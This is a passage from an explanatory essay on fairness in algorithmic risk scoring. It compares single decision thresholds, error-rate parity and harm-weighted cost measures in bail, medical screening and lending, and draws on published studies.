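This is Elkan's cut-off in another form. A *c* of 0.2 means that a missed violent crime counts as much as four needless detentions. The result also holds if the jail has a fixed number of places, since the court prevents the most crime by filling them with the riskiest defendants.

### How fairness constraints split the threshold

Now suppose the court must detain the same share of each group, say 30%. The best way to do this is to detain the riskiest 30% of each. If 30% of one group have a risk above 25%, and 30% of the other have a risk above 15%, the cut-offs are 25% and 15%. They would be the same only if the riskiest 30% of both groups started at the same level of risk.

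The argument for equal false positive rates takes an extra step. Corbett-Davies and colleagues first show that the court should still use a cut-off within each group. Suppose it instead held ten people with a 10% risk while releasing others in the same group with a 40% risk. Freeing those ten would release nine harmless people, on average. The court could then detain 15 of the people with a 40% risk, of whom nine would also be harmless on average. The false positive rate would not change, but the court would prevent six crimes instead of one. Swaps like this improve the rule until everyone detained in the group is riskier than everyone released.

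If a common cut-off produces different false positive rates, a court that has to equalize them must raise the cut-off for the group with the higher rate, lower it for the other group, or do both. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of a court that detains Black defendants at a 20% risk and white defendants at 10%, so it jails a white defendant with a 15% risk but releases a Black defendant with the same risk. Allowing some difference between the false positive rates brings the two cut-offs closer together, but they become equal only if a common cut-off already keeps the difference within the allowed limit.

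### Infra-marginality

Different base rates can produce different error rates, but they are not the only cause. In the next example, 20% of each group would reoffend, and the court detains everyone with a risk of at least 25%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| At 10% risk, released | 500 | 800 |
| At 30% risk, detained | 500 | 0 |
| At 60% risk, detained | 0 | 200 |
| Would reoffend | 200 | 200 |
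| Harmless people detained | 350 | 80 |
| **False positive rate** | **44%** | **10%** |
| **False negative rate** | **25%** | **40%** |

The court applies the same standard to everyone, yet harmless people in group A are more than four times as likely to go to jail. This happens because half of group A are only just above the cut-off, while most of group B are clearly low-risk and the rest are clearly high-risk. A court's bias shows in how it treats people near the cut-off, where a biased court requires less evidence of danger from one group than from another. But an error rate is an average over everyone, including people far from the cut-off, so it can differ between groups even when the court holds them to the same standard, a problem economists call infra-marginality.

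To bring group A's false positive rate down to 10%, the court would have to release about 386 of the 500 people at 30% risk. Of those released, 270 would not reoffend and 116 would. A cut-off of 25% implies that one missed offence is as bad as three needless detentions, so by the court's own weights, it would accept harm equal to 348 needless detentions to avoid 270.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example based on survey data from about 15,000 American adults. If doctors screen everyone with at least a 1.5% risk of diabetes, they test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, the figures are 79% and 67%. To test 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the cut-off to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. This would benefit nobody and leave people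 in both groups worse off, because some Asian Americans would miss a worthwhile test and some white Americans would have one that was not worth the trouble.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* also proves that such conflicts are normal. For "almost every" set of risk distributions, the rule that maximises utility violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. "Almost every" means that a set drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. However, the theorem is about exact equality, so rates of 20% and 20.1% count as a violation. A court cannot use it to estimate how large the gap will be or how much utility would be lost by closing it.

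Diabetes screening is also an easy case for the single threshold, because the patient bears the burden of the test and gets the benefit. In bail decisions, equalising the rates in the table would help 270 harmless people, but some released defendants would go on to harm others. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in the first version of the same paper, reply that the harms and benefits of detention fall mostly within one community, since most victims of violent crime know the offender. Hellman's objection to Huq applies here too, because a benefit to a defendant's neighbours does not make his detention fair to him.

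### Whether unequal error rates give anyone a complaint

If a single threshold produces the most utility, equalizing error rates means giving some of it up. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equal error rates are not a kind of fairness that justifies this loss. Anyone who makes decisions under uncertainty exposes people to a risk of error. For Long, the procedure is fair if it gives proper weight to those people's interests, and the threshold reflects that weight.

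This makes calibration important. If a risk score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants, a judge who detains everyone with an 8 is in effect setting a lower threshold for Black defendants.

Long thinks unequal false positive rates are different, and he illustrates this with a teacher who grades two sections of a course. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both sections, 80% of the teacher's Bs are correct. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, 2 of them wrongly, and 20 in Section 2, 4 of them wrongly. So 10% of the papers that deserve an A in Section 1 get a B, compared with 40% in Section 2.

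Filbert, one of the four, complains that being in Section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. But the teacher would have graded his paper the same way in Section 1, so he has no reason to wish he had been there. If the teacher had been harsher with Section 1 and given it 12 Bs, three of them wrong, Filbert would have had reason to prefer Section 2, even though its false positive rate would still have been higher, at 40% against 15%. Long concludes that a gap in false positive rates gives nobody a complaint about fairness, because it gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group.

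Filbert could change sections without changing his paper, but a defendant's race may affect what is in his record. If police stop Black people more often, a harmless Black defendant may have prior arrests that he would not have had if he were white. Those arrests raise his score, so he does have a reason to wish he belonged to the other group. Long could answer that his real complaint is about the policing, or about a score that overstates his risk, and that the court should correct the score and then apply one threshold. That would be sound if the court can tell how far the score is off.

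Long also imagines a programme that gives money to people at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants in Broward County had the higher false positive rate, so equalising it could mean raising the threshold for Black applicants and refusing them money that equally risky white applicants received. Equalising false negative rates instead, as *Aequitas* recommends for programmes that help people, would also mean a lower threshold for white applicants or a higher one for Black applicants, because white defendants had the higher false negative rate. A defender of error-rate parity would have to accept these different thresholds, perhaps because the scores miss more of the white people who need help.

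Equal error rates may seem fair because they would be fair if the facts were known. In Long's example, the organiser of a caving trip knows that 150 people are short enough to go but has only 120 places. A fair lottery gives each of them, man or woman, the same one-in-five chance of missing out. A court cannot hold such a lottery among harmless defendants because it does not know which defendants are harmless.

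### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) uses a thought experiment to test eleven criteria. Everyone gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better. For simplicity, Hedden assumes the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

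| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria, including predictive parity, which Northpointe relied on, and satisfies only calibration within groups. Yet it treats nobody unfairly on the basis of their room, so Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness.

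Hedden admits that rooms are not much like races or sexes. A person's room has no history of oppression behind it and does not affect how the coin lands. He answers, correctly, that one clear counterexample is enough to show that a condition is not necessary. But a court wants to know about race, not every possible way of grouping people. The gap in error rates in his example is also likely only because the rooms are small. If 10,000 people went at random to each room, the two mixtures of coins would be almost identical, and so would the error rates. A large gap between large groups is therefore a sign that something other than chance has sorted people, and Hedden accepts that such a gap may be evidence of unfairness.

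A defendant's risk score is based on how often other people with similar records reoffended, whereas a coin's label states a fact about that coin. *People Are Not Coins*, a reply to Hedden summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, concludes that his argument does not apply to most of today's automated decision systems. It agrees that the ten criteria are not necessary for every system, but argues that they may be necessary for some widely used ones.

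Others question whether even calibration is necessary. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen observes that people do not usually think a hiring process is unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. Loi and Heitz find the coin example persuasive but warn against generalising from single cases in either direction.

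Hedden's argument is also about predictions, but a court has to make decisions. He leaves open the possibility that a court should respond to injustice elsewhere by using different risk thresholds for different groups, so someone could accept his argument about the coins and still reject the single threshold.

### Discrimination through calibrated scores

A single threshold is only as fair as the risk estimates it uses. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a malicious official who wants to free every white defendant. In both groups 20% would reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a score above 30%. He uses Black defendants' records to give them risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated, because in each group 20% of the people who score 20% reoffend. Yet every white defendant goes free, including those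 whose records would have put them at 40%.

Scores and outcomes alone cannot show that a designer left out useful data in order to discriminate, because a model built in good faith with poor data on white defendants would produce the same ones. In redlining, a similar practice, banks judged loan applicants by their neighbourhood and ignored the incomes and credit histories that would have identified good borrowers in poor minority areas.

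Ignoring information helped the favoured group in the bail example and hurt the disfavoured group in redlining. Whether it helps or hurts a group depends on where the cut-off lies. If the official's court detained everyone above 15%, it would jail every white defendant on the same scores, while Black defendants at 10% went free. Courts that consider failing to prevent a violent crime very harmful will set low cut-offs. When the cut-off is below a group's average risk, poor information about that group tends to hurt its harmless members.

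Error rates are useful here as a warning. Under the official's original scheme, the false positive rate is zero for white defendants and well above zero for Black defendants, which would give an auditor good reason to examine the model. Corbett-Davies and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone has rigged a risk score in this way. But they found that a standard statistical model predicted violent reoffending in Broward County slightly better than COMPAS, so a tool can fail to use useful information without anyone intending it.

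Estimates can also be wrong because the same facts predict different things in different groups. COMPAS is roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, about 55% of women with a score of 7 reoffend, compared with about 65% of men, and a woman with a 7 is about as risky as a man with a 5. A court that detains everyone with a 7 therefore detains women at a lower risk than men. In the diabetes example, when the model leaves out race, a nominal cut-off of 1.5% corresponds to an actual risk of about 1% for white patients and 3% for Asian patients.

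The usual remedy is to let the model use the person's group. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and Corbett-Davies and Goel report that the state's Supreme Court approved this in 2016 because it makes predictions more accurate. So a court may have to choose between ignoring group membership and treating people with the same risk the same way.

### When errors cost some people more

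The bail model assumes that every detention costs the same. If the cost varies, the best rule detains person *i* when their risk *p* is above *c*ᵢ, the cost of detaining that person. Suppose detention costs 0.2 for most defendants but 0.3 for the sole carer of young children. The rule would then release a carer with a 25% risk but detain most other defendants with the same risk.

Long, like Corbett-Davies and Goel, accepts that different thresholds for different races could be justified if detention does more harm to Black defendants or their communities. Long adds that when a community loses many harmless people to jail, each further loss may do more damage there than it would elsewhere. A high false positive rate would then be a reason to raise the threshold, but only because it makes each error worse. The threshold that reflects this harm need not equalise error rates.

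High stakes make this exception more important. A bad film does about the same harm to most viewers, a wasted evening, but one defendant may lose a job and a home because of a month in jail while another loses neither. When a decision can do more harm, that harm can vary more from person to person, which makes a single value of *c* harder to defend.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* recommends judging a policy by its consequences. This leads to a single threshold when people agree about the benefits and an error does the same harm whoever it affects, but the paper does not recommend a single threshold everywhere. In one simulation, a million applicants compete for 250,000 college places, and the admissions committee wants its students to be both well prepared and diverse. The committee may need a separate threshold for each group to get the best combination. Requiring a causal version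 of equalized odds would produce a class both less diverse and less prepared than the committee could have admitted. Demographic parity and equal false positive rates are less restrictive, and policies that satisfy them are sometimes among the best available.

A court that lets the threshold vary has to decide whose losses count. Long asks whether a court that counts losses to family and friends should be more willing to detain irritating people, because fewer people would miss them. Counting only the defendant's own losses would avoid that result, but the court would then ignore the losses to the carer's children.

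## The case for weighing harms instead of equalising error rates

A court that considers how detention would harm a carer and her children is already looking at more than error rates. The false positive rate is the share of harmless people whom a court detains, whether for a night or a year. Some researchers therefore see error rates as stand-ins for harm and would rather compare the harm directly. They don't need a separate rule for how much inequality to allow at given stakes, because their measure of harm already includes the stakes.

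Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, argue that disadvantage lies in the effects of decisions rather than the decisions themselves. The usual metrics implicitly treat a favourable decision as benefiting everyone equally. Their counterexample is a medical treatment that helps patients who have a disease but has severe side effects for those who don't. Treating two groups at the same rate could then leave one much better off than the other.

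### A cost matrix for the decision subject

The four cells of Elkan's cost matrix, which recorded each outcome's cost to the decision-maker, can also record its cost to the person being judged. A simple version for bail sets the cost of detaining a harmless person at 1.

| | Would not reoffend | Would reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| **Released** | 0 | 0 |
| **Detained** | 1 | *w* |

The weight *w* is the cost of detention to someone who would have reoffended. If *w* is 0, only wrongful detention counts. If *w* is 1, detention counts the same for everyone. A group's expected loss is the average over its members, which for a base rate *p* is

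*L* = (1 − *p*) × FPR + *w* × *p* × (1 − FNR).

Credit is more complicated, because a loan can hurt the borrower. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, use these values for borrowers, with gains as positive numbers:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| **Loan granted** | +10 | −5 |
| **Loan refused** | −1 | 0 |

A borrower who repays with probability *q* can expect 10*q* − 5(1 − *q*) from a loan and −*q* from a refusal. The loan is better for the borrower if *q* is above 5/16, or about 31%. Below that, approval leaves the applicant worse off on average than refusal. An auditor who checks only for wrongful refusals, as *Aequitas* would suggest, misses this harm.

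### Three ways to compare groups

Once each group has an expected loss, someone has to decide which pairs of losses are fair. Suppose a court can choose among three rules for two groups of equal size.

| Loss per 100 members | Group A | Group B | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 10 | 16 | 26 | 6 |
| Rule 2 | 17 | 17 | 34 | 0 |
| Rule 3 | 14 | 15 | 29 | 1 |

Anyone who cares only about the total loss chooses Rule 1. An egalitarian, in the sense these papers use, minimises the gap between the groups and chooses Rule 2, even though both groups would be better off under Rule 3. A Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the loss of the worse-off group and chooses Rule 3. A prioritarian adds up the losses, with extra weight on the worse-off group, and chooses Rule 1 if that weight is less than four times the other group's and Rule 3 if it is more.

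Error-rate parity is egalitarian in this sense, so it shares the weakness of Rule 2. A court can satisfy parity by treating one group worse without helping the other.

### Burden per head and burden per harmless person

Wilms and Heitz show that the familiar fairness criteria are special cases of comparing average losses. The criteria differ in what counts as a loss and whom the average covers.

| What counts as a loss | Averaged over | Equal losses mean |
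|---|---|---|
| any flag | everyone in the group | demographic parity |
| a wrongful flag | harmless members | equal false positive rates |
| a wrongful flag | flagged members | predictive parity |
| a wrongful flag | everyone in the group | equal burden per head |

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses the measure in the last row, which it describes as a variant of equal opportunity. This measure can give a very different answer from equal opportunity itself. Suppose a court has achieved equalized odds for the two groups from earlier, which have base rates of 50% and 20%.

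| Per 1,000 members | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 160 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| **False positive rate** | **20%** | **20%** |
| **Wrongly flagged, of all members** | **10%** | **16%** |
| **Flagged at all, of all members** | **40%** | **28%** |

The groups have equal false positive rates, but group B has more wrongful flags per head because a larger share of its members are harmless. To equalise wrongful flags at 13% of each group, the court would need a false positive rate of 26% in group A and about 16% in group B. Group A is worse off when all flags are counted, including correct ones.

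The COMPAS figures show the same effect on a smaller scale. The tool wrongly flagged 22% of all Black defendants and 14% of all white defendants, a ratio of about 1.5, compared with 1.9 for false positive rates.

The case for counting only harmless people is that they are the ones with grounds to complain about being detained. A harmless member of group A is no safer from jail because many others in the group would reoffend. Counting per head can also hide severe mistreatment of harmless people. Suppose 990 of a group's 1,000 members would reoffend and the court detains all ten who would not. The false positive rate is 100%, but the burden per head is only 1%. A group of the same size with only ten reoffenders and a false positive rate of 2% has a burden per head of about 2%, so it would seem to be treated worse.

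The per-head measure has a similar defect over time. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that a refusal can make people less creditworthy. If the damage is large enough, a stricter lender may later record fewer wrongful refusals per head only because some of the people it refused no longer qualify.

Counting per head makes more sense if the concern is what a community loses, such as wages and parents. But then it is hard to see why only wrongful detentions should count, since a child misses a jailed father whether or not he would have reoffended. The father also loses just as much liberty, and at the bail stage he has not yet committed the predicted offence. Setting *w* at 0 ignores all of this, perhaps because people who would reoffend seem to deserve detention. In the table, group B bears the greater loss if *w* is below one third, and group A does if it is above. So a court cannot say which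 group it burdens more until it has decided how much the detention of people who would reoffend matters.

### Equal costs and calibrated scores

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, proposed an early way to equalise costs instead of rates. They give each group a cost

*g* = *a* × FPR + *b* × FNR

and require *g* to be the same for both groups. The weights *a* and *b* can differ between groups and can depend on the base rate. Setting *a* to 1 and *b* to 0 gives equal false positive rates, while setting *a* to 1 − *p* and *b* to 0 gives equal burdens per head.

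They also want the scores to stay calibrated, so they define the error rates using the scores themselves. The false positive rate is the average score of people who do not reoffend, and the false negative rate is the average amount by which reoffenders' scores fall short of 100%. As in the theorem for risk scores, calibration links these two averages, so the scores can satisfy only one equal-cost constraint.

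Suppose the best available scores give harmless people an average of 15% in group A and 10% in group B. The court can then equalise the averages only by making the scores for group B worse. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no method does this better than withholding information at random. To raise group B's average to 15%, the court would have to ignore the records of a randomly chosen half of the group and give those people the group's base rate of 20% instead, which would do nothing for group A. If the average in group A had been 30%, no calibrated scores for group B could have matched it, since giving everyone the base rate produces an average of only 20%.

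The choice of denominator determines which group's records the court ignores. Multiplying each group's average by its share of harmless people gives 7.5% in group A and 8% in group B. Group B is now slightly worse off, so the court would have to withhold about 3% of the predictions in group A.

Pleiss and colleagues expect most practitioners to object to this, especially in health care and criminal justice. They suggest that choosing between calibration and equal error costs may be better than looking for a compromise.

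### What it takes to reduce unequal harm

If harm and utility conflict, a decision-maker needs to know which compromises are worth considering. A rule is on the Pareto frontier if no other rule does better on one of the two without doing worse on the other. Wilms and Heitz prove that every rule on the frontier uses a threshold for each group, as long as a single score measures fairness and depends on the groups' average benefits. This holds for egalitarian, Rawlsian and prioritarian scores, and for partial fairness as well as exact equality.

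Surprisingly, the threshold can move in the wrong direction. One simulation has two groups, whose average chances of a good outcome are 45% and 62.5%. In a medical version of this example, the outcome is having a disease that the clinic can treat. Treatment gives a sick patient a benefit of 1 and a healthy patient a harm of 1. The clinic itself gains 1 from treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one, so without a fairness constraint it treats everyone with at least a 33% chance of having the disease.

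The second group benefits more from treatment. To bring the gap in average benefit below 0.18, the best rule treats people in that group only if their chance of disease is below a cut-off, which means turning away the patients most likely to be sick. It does this because the clinic loses less per unit of patient benefit removed when it refuses the likeliest cases. Refusing someone with a 95% chance of disease removes 0.9 of expected benefit to patients, and the clinic loses 0.925. Refusing someone with a 70% chance removes 0.4, and the clinic loses 0.55.

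Few doctors would be willing to follow such a rule. A Rawlsian would have no reason to ask for it, since taking benefits from the better-off group does nothing for the worse-off group.

Forbidding the use of group membership may not prevent group-specific thresholds. Wilms and Heitz examined an existing fairness algorithm that had no access to the protected attribute, using census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. When the algorithm reduced the gap in acceptance rates to five percentage points, its decisions still approximated a separate threshold for each group, presumably because it used other features that correlate with membership. This is one algorithm on one dataset, but it suggests that a court or bank could apply separate thresholds without knowing it.

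Gupta and colleagues let the people involved choose the compromise. They calculate one utility for the decision-maker and one for each group of decision subjects, and a "social planner" then scores the groups' utilities by an egalitarian or Rawlsian standard. The parties see the whole frontier of trade-offs before they choose a rule. In a test on 1,000 German credit applications, rules that offered the best trade-offs between accuracy and equal opportunity often did poorly when the researchers measured utilities instead.

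With separate thresholds for men and women, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum utility under the Rawlsian standard of fairness. Under the egalitarian standard, which requires removing the gap entirely, it kept less than 75%.

Gupta and colleagues also tried rules that grant loans by lottery, where an applicant's odds rise smoothly with their score. On a larger set of loan data from the lender Home Credit, they measured how much of the range between the worst and the ideal outcomes the available rules covered. With one rule for everyone, lotteries raised the share covered from 1% to 30% on the egalitarian measure and left it at 85% on the Rawlsian measure.

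This is compatible with the proof that the best rules are fixed thresholds. Gupta and colleagues compared lotteries only with thresholds that accept the safest applicants, whereas the proof also allows thresholds that accept the riskiest and reject the safest. The proof also assumes that each group can have its own rule. A lottery may therefore be the best option for a lender that must use the same rule for both groups, or that refuses to reject its safest applicants.

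### Consequences outside the matrix

A four-cell matrix leaves out most of a decision's effects. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (Card and Smith, 2020) examines fairness research from the standpoint of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. A consequentialist chooses the action with the highest expected value, counting all its effects on everyone, including those in the distant future. By that standard, much of the research depends on doubtful assumptions.

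Card and Smith give the example of a request for a loan. Treating it as a yes-or-no question ignores everything else the lender could do with the money, such as lending it to someone in greater need. Another of their examples is a legislator who regulates lending and has to predict how banks will respond. They think fairness research has concentrated on the case between these two, a bank setting its lending policy, and has largely ignored the wider context.

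Valdrighi and colleagues add one of the missing effects by modelling how loans change future applicants. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. The lender expects to break even on the current loan to an applicant exactly at its cut-off. If the applicant repays, the lender gains a better customer, and if the applicant defaults, the lender can refuse the next application. Approving the loan therefore benefits the lender on average, so it can afford to lend to applicants slightly below the cut-off.

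They tested this in a simulation of 500,000 applicants, using American credit-score data for Black and white borrowers. The lender lost 5 on a default and gained 1 on a repaid loan, which puts the cut-off at a one-in-six chance of default. A default lowered a score by 150 points and a refusal lowered it by 50. Under the Rawlsian standard, when a rule gave fairness little weight, some fairer rule did at least as well for both the lender and the worse-off group and better for one of them.

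| Score gained by repaying | Threshold for Black applicants that maximises immediate profit | Threshold at which the rule is no longer worse all round |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 points | about 655 | about 620 |
| 75 points | about 655 | about 580 |
| 150 points | about 655 | about 550 |

The threshold for white applicants stayed at about 600, but under the egalitarian standard it rose, at one point to about 700, and the lender lost good white customers. In the 75-point case, the lender then did best by ignoring fairness.

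Lending to more people does not always help them. If repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default takes away 150, a loan lowers the expected score of anyone whose risk of default is above one in three. The lender tends to lose money on these loans too. When the risk is between one in six and one in three, the lender still loses money on average, but the borrower's score rises on average.

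The same model gives a good reason to distrust error counts. In an extreme version, repayment adds nothing to an applicant's credit score and default still lowers it by 150 points. As the lender approves more Black applicants, more of them default and their scores fall. The lender's accuracy improves because more of its later refusals are correct, so a measure based on errors improves while the applicants become less creditworthy. The model covers only one round of lending, and its score changes are assumptions, but the danger doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

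### Equal stakes when people respond

People may also change their behaviour because they anticipate the consequences of a classification. Penn and Patty model an institution that can adjust penalties until the groups' base rates match. They use "equal stakes" to mean that the same classification has the same consequences in every group, and ask when an institution can keep equal stakes and still have equal error rates and equal predictive values.

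Let *r* be the difference in value to a person between a favourable and an unfavourable classification, and let *e* be how much complying with the rules raises the chance of a favourable one. A person complies if the burden of doing so is at most *r* × *e*. Equal error rates make *e* the same in both groups, so if *r* is also the same, both groups have the same limit. Base rates then match only if the burden of complying is within that limit for the same share of each group.

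Penn and Patty work through three cases, each with a different spread of compliance costs.

| | Compliance with nothing at stake | With equal stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Costs are higher throughout the second group | 50% and 16% | compliance can never match |
| Costs are higher on average in the second group but vary more in the first | 50% and 16% | both reach 84% |
| Costs are lower on average in the second group and vary more in the first | 50% and 84% | both fall to 16% |

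In the first case, the institution can bring both groups to 50%, but only by attaching larger consequences to classification in the second group. In the third case, equal stakes work only if the institution rewards people for breaking the rules, which defeats the purpose of having rules. The model suits tax compliance or benefit rules better than decisions based on a criminal record, which nobody can change.

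Whether stakes are equal also depends on how one measures the consequence. A $500 fine is a much greater hardship for a poor person than for a rich one. A fine that rises with income is unequal in money but may be closer to equal in harm. Error rates do not reflect this difference, but a cost matrix can if someone is able to estimate its values.

### Measuring harm and setting the weights

Measuring the harms is difficult. Card and Smith doubt that anyone can yet measure well-being in a way that allows fair comparisons between people, who differ in temperament and in how they report their own lives. A court would also have to estimate how a defendant's life would have gone if it had decided differently.

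Defenders of the approach can reply that error rates involve weights too. Equalising false positive rates gives every wrongful detention a weight of 1, however long it lasts, and every correct one a weight of 0. Those numbers are no better founded than an estimate of days in jail or wages lost. But they have a practical advantage, since an outside auditor can count errors without asking the agency how harmful it thinks they are. An agency that sets its own weights can choose ones that make its record look fair. In the bail example, moving *w* from 0.3 to 0.4 changes which group bears the greater loss.

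Weights that differ between groups are even riskier. Gupta and colleagues note that a wrongful refusal may do more harm to people with few alternatives, which is a good reason to give it more weight in their case. But if a court measured the cost of detention by lost wages, detaining unemployed people would count as less costly. Card and Smith conclude that any way of valuing outcomes is "inherently contested and political". Asking officials for their cost ratios would at least make the weights public, but defendants might reasonably want a say in them too.

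Even with accurate weights, a group's average harm gives little information about how that harm is distributed within the group. Jailing 100 harmless people for a week each and jailing two for 50 weeks each both add up to 100 weeks in jail. Card and Smith raise this objection to adding up well-being across a society. It also applies to Rawlsian comparisons of groups, since the worst-off person may belong to the better-off group. Wilms and Heitz acknowledge that their framework does not cover utilities that vary between individuals.

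Under the random withholding that Pleiss and colleagues describe, a person can fare badly even when the averages match. Suppose a court detains everyone with a score of at least 15%. A member of group B whose record gives him a score of 2% would normally go home. If the court randomly ignores his record, he gets the group's score of 20% and goes to jail.

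## What fairness constraints cost in lending

The cost of a fairness criterion is easier to measure in lending than in most fields, because much of it is lost profit. A good borrower who is refused a loan loses an opportunity, which is worse than getting a poor film recommendation but usually less serious than spending a month in jail, although the EU's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk. Approval can also harm borrowers who cannot repay, by leaving them with debts and a damaged credit record. A criterion that gets more people approved may therefore cost the lender money without helping the people it was meant for.

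### One lender, five rules

Hardt and colleagues made the best-known estimates, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The data are more than twenty years old, so the results are best read as historical. People counted as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any debt over the next 18 to 24 months. The hypothetical lender breaks even on a borrower with an 18% risk of default, so one default cancels the profit from about four and a half repaid loans.

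| Rule | What is the same for every race | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | the risk of default at the cut-off | 100% |
| Race-blind | the credit score at the cut-off | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | the share of good borrowers approved | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | the shares of good borrowers and of defaulters approved | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | the share of all applicants approved | 69.8% |

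The first two rules differ because the same score meant slightly different risks for different races. To maximise profit, the lender set a separate score cut-off for each race so that the risk at the cut-off was always 18%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues defend this kind of single risk threshold. Ignoring race cost the lender only 0.7% of its profit.

Under both rules, Black people who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than other good borrowers did. Equal opportunity closed that gap and reduced profit by 7.2%, less than a quarter of the reduction under demographic parity. Demographic parity reversed the gap, so good Black borrowers qualified more easily than other good borrowers.

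Equalized odds cost the lender nearly three times as much as equal opportunity. The scores predicted default best for white people, and equal opportunity lets a lender use that extra accuracy to refuse more of the white applicants who would default. Under equalized odds, the lender gives up that advantage by setting two cut-offs for each race and approving some of the people between them at random. It also lends more cautiously, which makes it slightly harder for applicants of every race who would repay to get a loan.

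This is a problem for the view that serious decisions call for equality in both error rates. Here, requiring the second equality cost another 12.6 points of profit and, if anything, left good borrowers worse off. It did stop the lender from approving a larger share of defaulters among minorities than among white people, but that is worth the lost profit only if bad loans do those borrowers real harm.

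The ranking of the criteria by cost is more reliable than the size of each cost, since nobody observed an actual lender's profits. Hardt and colleagues also measured default on any account, which is far more common than default on a new loan. At the score where 18% of people defaulted on something, only about 2% would have defaulted on a given new loan. They chose the broader measure because it shows the differences between the criteria more clearly. A credit bureau can also observe it for people whom a particular lender would turn away. A lender rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it cannot easily count its own wrongful refusals.

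### The argument for equalized odds in credit

Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, argue that bad loans matter, because defaulting can hurt a customer more than being refused a loan. They use this comparison to choose between fairness criteria.

Demographic parity works badly in lending. If more people in one group are unable to repay, approving both groups at the same rate will produce more defaults in that group and may widen the wealth gap that the lender hoped to narrow. Predictive parity, applied here to approvals instead of flags, can be met when a lender refuses far more of the good borrowers in one group, as long as its approvals are equally reliable in both. Requiring it would also change little, because ordinary training tends to produce it anyway. The remaining option is equalized odds, also called separation, which allows approval rates to differ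 when repayment rates do but requires both kinds of error to be equally common in each group.

Separation does not include the costs of the two errors, although its defenders say it accounts for the difference between them. Suppose a lender approves 20% of future defaulters in each of two groups, and 30% of the first group and 10% of the second would default. Out of every 100 applicants in each group, six in the first and two in the second get a loan they cannot repay. If bad loans are the main harm, the first group suffers three times as much of it, even though the error rates are equal. The objections to the other criteria are stronger than the argument for separation.

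Kozodoi and colleagues also say that separation (equalized odds) would be inadequate where everyone prefers the same outcome, as in college admission. Almost every defendant prefers release to jail, so by that reasoning equalized odds suits lending better than bail. This is hard to reconcile with Ruf and colleagues' advice to insist on equalized odds for bail and parole.

### Prices from seven sets of loan data

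Kozodoi and colleagues tested eight ways of making credit models fairer on seven datasets, which ranged from 1,000 to 307,511 applications. The protected group was applicants under 25. On their assumptions, a repaid loan earns the lender 26.6% of the amount lent and a default costs it 27.5% on average, since many defaulters eventually repay in full. Default is much less costly for this lender than for the one Hardt and colleagues imagined. The profit formula in the Kozodoi study also subtracts the interest lost by refusing customers who would have repaid, so the result differs somewhat from the profit in a bank's accounts.

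| Method | How it works | Change in profit | Change in the error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice remover | penalises predictions that reveal the group | −4.3% | 9% smaller |
| Meta fair algorithm | trains with a limit on the difference between groups | −7.3% | 21% larger |
| Disparate impact remover | alters the inputs so that they no longer reveal the group | −10.6% | 5% smaller |
| Adversarial debiasing | trains against a second model that tries to guess the group | −13.9% | 3% smaller |
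| Reweighing | resamples the training data to balance groups and outcomes | −23.0% | 61% smaller |
| Platt scaling | recalibrates the scores for each group | −27.0% | 108% larger |
| Reject option | changes borderline decisions to favour the disadvantaged group | −30.7% | 75% smaller |
| Equalized odds adjustment | resets each group's cut-offs after training | −59.7% | 11% larger |

The two methods that closed most of the gap were expensive. Of the four cheapest, three narrowed it by less than a tenth and one widened it. The adjustment that Hardt and colleagues designed to equalise error rates performed worst, costing the lender more than half its profit and leaving the gap larger on average. This may be because young applicants are rare (only 2% of one dataset), and an adjustment fitted to a few cases can go wrong on new ones.

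Kozodoi and colleagues also identified the best combinations of profit and fairness that any method achieved on each dataset, which were better than the averages. Among these, bringing the gap below 0.2 cost an average of 4.9% of profit, or less than a cent per euro lent, while eliminating it cost more than 35%. They conclude that lenders can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at fairly low cost.

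How reasonable that level is depends on the measure. With false positives as good borrowers refused and false negatives as defaulters approved, it is

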